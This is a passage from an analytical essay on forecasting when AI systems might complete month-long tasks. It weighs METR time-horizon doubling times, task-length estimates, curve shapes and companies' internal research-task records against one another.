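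| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 50% success, all tasks | 50% success, private tasks only | 80% success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 25 months | 29 months | 46 months |

On all tasks, a model would therefore reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent success between early 2027 and early 2028. The next column starts from 7.2 hours, which is Opus 4.6's horizon when METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. The last column starts from 70 minutes and assumes that the 80 percent horizon doubles as fast as the 50 percent one, as Kwa and colleagues found. Choosing a different window moves the date by over a year, and requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent can do the same.

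All three doubling times predate a correction that METR (2026) explained in March. A modelling mistake had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less, so the corrected doubling times are probably longer. The difference should be small, because a 20 percent cut is only a third of a doubling. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

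The starting point also matters. Even the slowest rate in the table gives early 2028, more than a year before the central estimate of Kwa and colleagues, whose doubling time was only slightly longer. The dates differ mainly because Opus 4.6 was well above the long-run line. A forecaster who starts from the latest model assumes that this lead will last, while one who starts from the line assumes that progress will return to it.

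Choosing a window means choosing a reference class of models. The long window includes more models, but the earliest, such as GPT-2, were much simpler systems, and METR never measured them on the new tasks. Models in the short window are built more like the next ones, but there are few of them. Kwa and colleagues said they had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and early 2025 because they had only seven leading models from that period.

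Later models allow a rough check. On METR's newer tasks, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed ten months later. The 207-day doubling time would give it a horizon of 5.5 hours, and the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models would give 8.6 hours. METR measured 12 hours. The faster rate came closer, but the 95 percent range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 60.6 hours, includes both forecasts. That range somewhat overstates the uncertainty about growth between the two models, because an unusually easy set of tasks would have raised both horizons.

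With so few models, the choice of window should depend partly on what caused the faster growth. Kwa and colleagues expected training on agent tasks and the automation of AI research to speed up the trend, and limits on computing power to slow it down. There is now some evidence about automation from an 11-week METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026 and described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that an index of the abilities of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. If this is right, developers now build models by a different process from the one behind the older models, and even a trend fitted to the 2024 window may be too slow.

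However, the investigation covers only one company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anyone who expects the faster rate to last would then have to explain why spending will keep accelerating.

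### Test tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions, require no knowledge of a particular employer, and have automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

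METR has since compared other fields and found that horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of about 7 minutes on tasks where its horizon is 100 times shorter. METR also found that results drop substantially when researchers judge work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. For example, a program can pass every automatic test and still be too poorly written or documented for anyone to use.

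In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a good measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite a METR study of video tasks and a separate study of a broad range of economically relevant work. In both, human time poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

Even within software, task length depends on who does the work. In Kwa and colleagues' test of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as you would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than you would expect from the maintainers' times. METR bases its task lengths on people new to the task, so a "12-hour" task might take an employee who knows the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. A month of an experienced employee's work is therefore more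 than a month on METR's scale.

Naam uses records from inside AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI systems' success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths, and it released more data in November. Google published similar figures for a single period. Naam reads the 80 percent horizon as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

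He then compares these figures with the horizons we would expect if METR's results held for current models. Since METR hadn't measured those models, he converts their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons. The expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Familiarity with the work could account for much of the gap. If OpenAI's researchers would do their own tasks 5 to 18 times as fast as a newcomer, the remaining gap is only about two- to sevenfold, which messier tasks and stricter judges could plausibly explain.

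A gap of this size delays the forecast but doesn't refute it. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings. If OpenAI's horizon grew as fast as METR's, its systems would complete month-long research tasks 80 percent of the time between early 2029 and late 2031, depending on the window. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending METR's chart would predict. If that continues, AI is both worse at real work than at test tasks and improving at it more slowly, so we can't correct for the difference with a fixed delay.

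Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks in a company's records can change. As models improve, researchers may give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out much of what researchers do.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

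Newsroom America attributes the difference to how models are trained. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This is harder to do when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Whether someone can quickly check the result is therefore a good candidate for splitting the class of tasks. We can usually determine it in advance, and there is a causal reason to expect it to matter. A month-long project belongs with METR's older tasks if it consists mostly of code with clear tests, but not if it requires deciding what is worth building.

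### Short tasks and long ones

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. People had completed just five of those under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the other 26. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a 167-hour project is more than five times as long as any task in the set.

By February 2026, METR (2026) was reporting that models had nearly saturated the enlarged set, meaning they could do most of it. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. When a model succeeds at most tasks, its horizon depends on a few long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve. Removing the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.2, almost entirely because of its high scores on a handful of machine-learning tasks.

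An even stranger example comes from METR's March analysis, which counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This can only improve the model's record, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the original curve shallower, which kept it higher for long tasks. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

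The estimated task lengths add more uncertainty. METR thinks 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, just as the highest scores in a noisy exam tend to include some luck. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

The predicted success rate on a month-long task depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the logistic formula gives Opus 4.6 a 17 percent chance of completing a 167-hour task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a curve on which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with every additional 12 hours, falling to about 1 in 16,000 for a 167-hour task. The constant-risk curve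 doesn't fit Opus 4.6 well on shorter tasks, since it puts the 80 percent horizon at almost four hours instead of 70 minutes. But the logistic curve's better fit on shorter tasks doesn't show that it is accurate for month-long ones.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results with a flexible curve instead of a straight line and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did. They see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern as the present ones. The horizon would shoot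 up if difficulty hardly increased over another range of lengths, and stall if difficulty rose steeply.

Some features of work also change as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees typically begin to finish onboarding and become useful after about that long. Much of what an employee learns in that time, such as why an earlier design failed or which customer to ask, would be missing from a self-contained test. Tasks designed not to need this knowledge can't measure how well an AI system would gather it.

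But a project that takes a month may not be one long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. If a manager can divide a month's project into one-hour pieces, AI may be able to do much of it long before any model has a 167-hour horizon. Reliability then becomes the main difficulty. A model that completes each piece correctly 99 percent of the time has only a 19 percent chance of getting all 167 right, so someone has to find and repair the failures. An AI system that can check its own work could do part of this.

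### What the steady trend supports

Despite these doubts, the horizon has grown at a fairly steady rate from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025, measured without their shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. They repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems, and also found exponential growth there, with a doubling time of about 70 days.

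The growth rate is also less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons. If METR's tasks are all easier than they look, every model's horizon is too high by a similar factor, and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, whereas one plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even a tenfold error in the horizons would change the predicted date by only 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 21 months.

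This is good evidence for grouping older models with newer ones. Like Moore's law, which passed the counterfactual resiliency test, the trend doesn't seem to depend on any one company or design. But ErnestScribbler varied the human times while keeping METR's tasks the same. When METR changed the tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the growth rate.

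Similar trends in other fields give some support to grouping test tasks with real work, because they suggest that progress isn't peculiar to software. But these trends come mostly from benchmarks, which share the clear instructions and automatic scores that real work lacks. The main evidence for grouping short tasks with long ones is that the horizon has already grown from seconds to minutes to hours without a lasting slowdown. This makes a sudden barrier at 30 hours somewhat less likely but doesn't rule one out, since the range so far already includes a stretch where longer tasks were hardly any harder.

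OpenAI's internal records could better test whether real work keeps pace, if the company keeps publishing them and the mix of tasks stays roughly the same. Depending on which of METR's three doubling times is used, an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 should grow to between about one hour and four and a half hours by October 2027. If the horizon is still under half an hour by then, METR's curve will be a poor guide to when AI can do a month of research, even if models keep completing longer test tasks.
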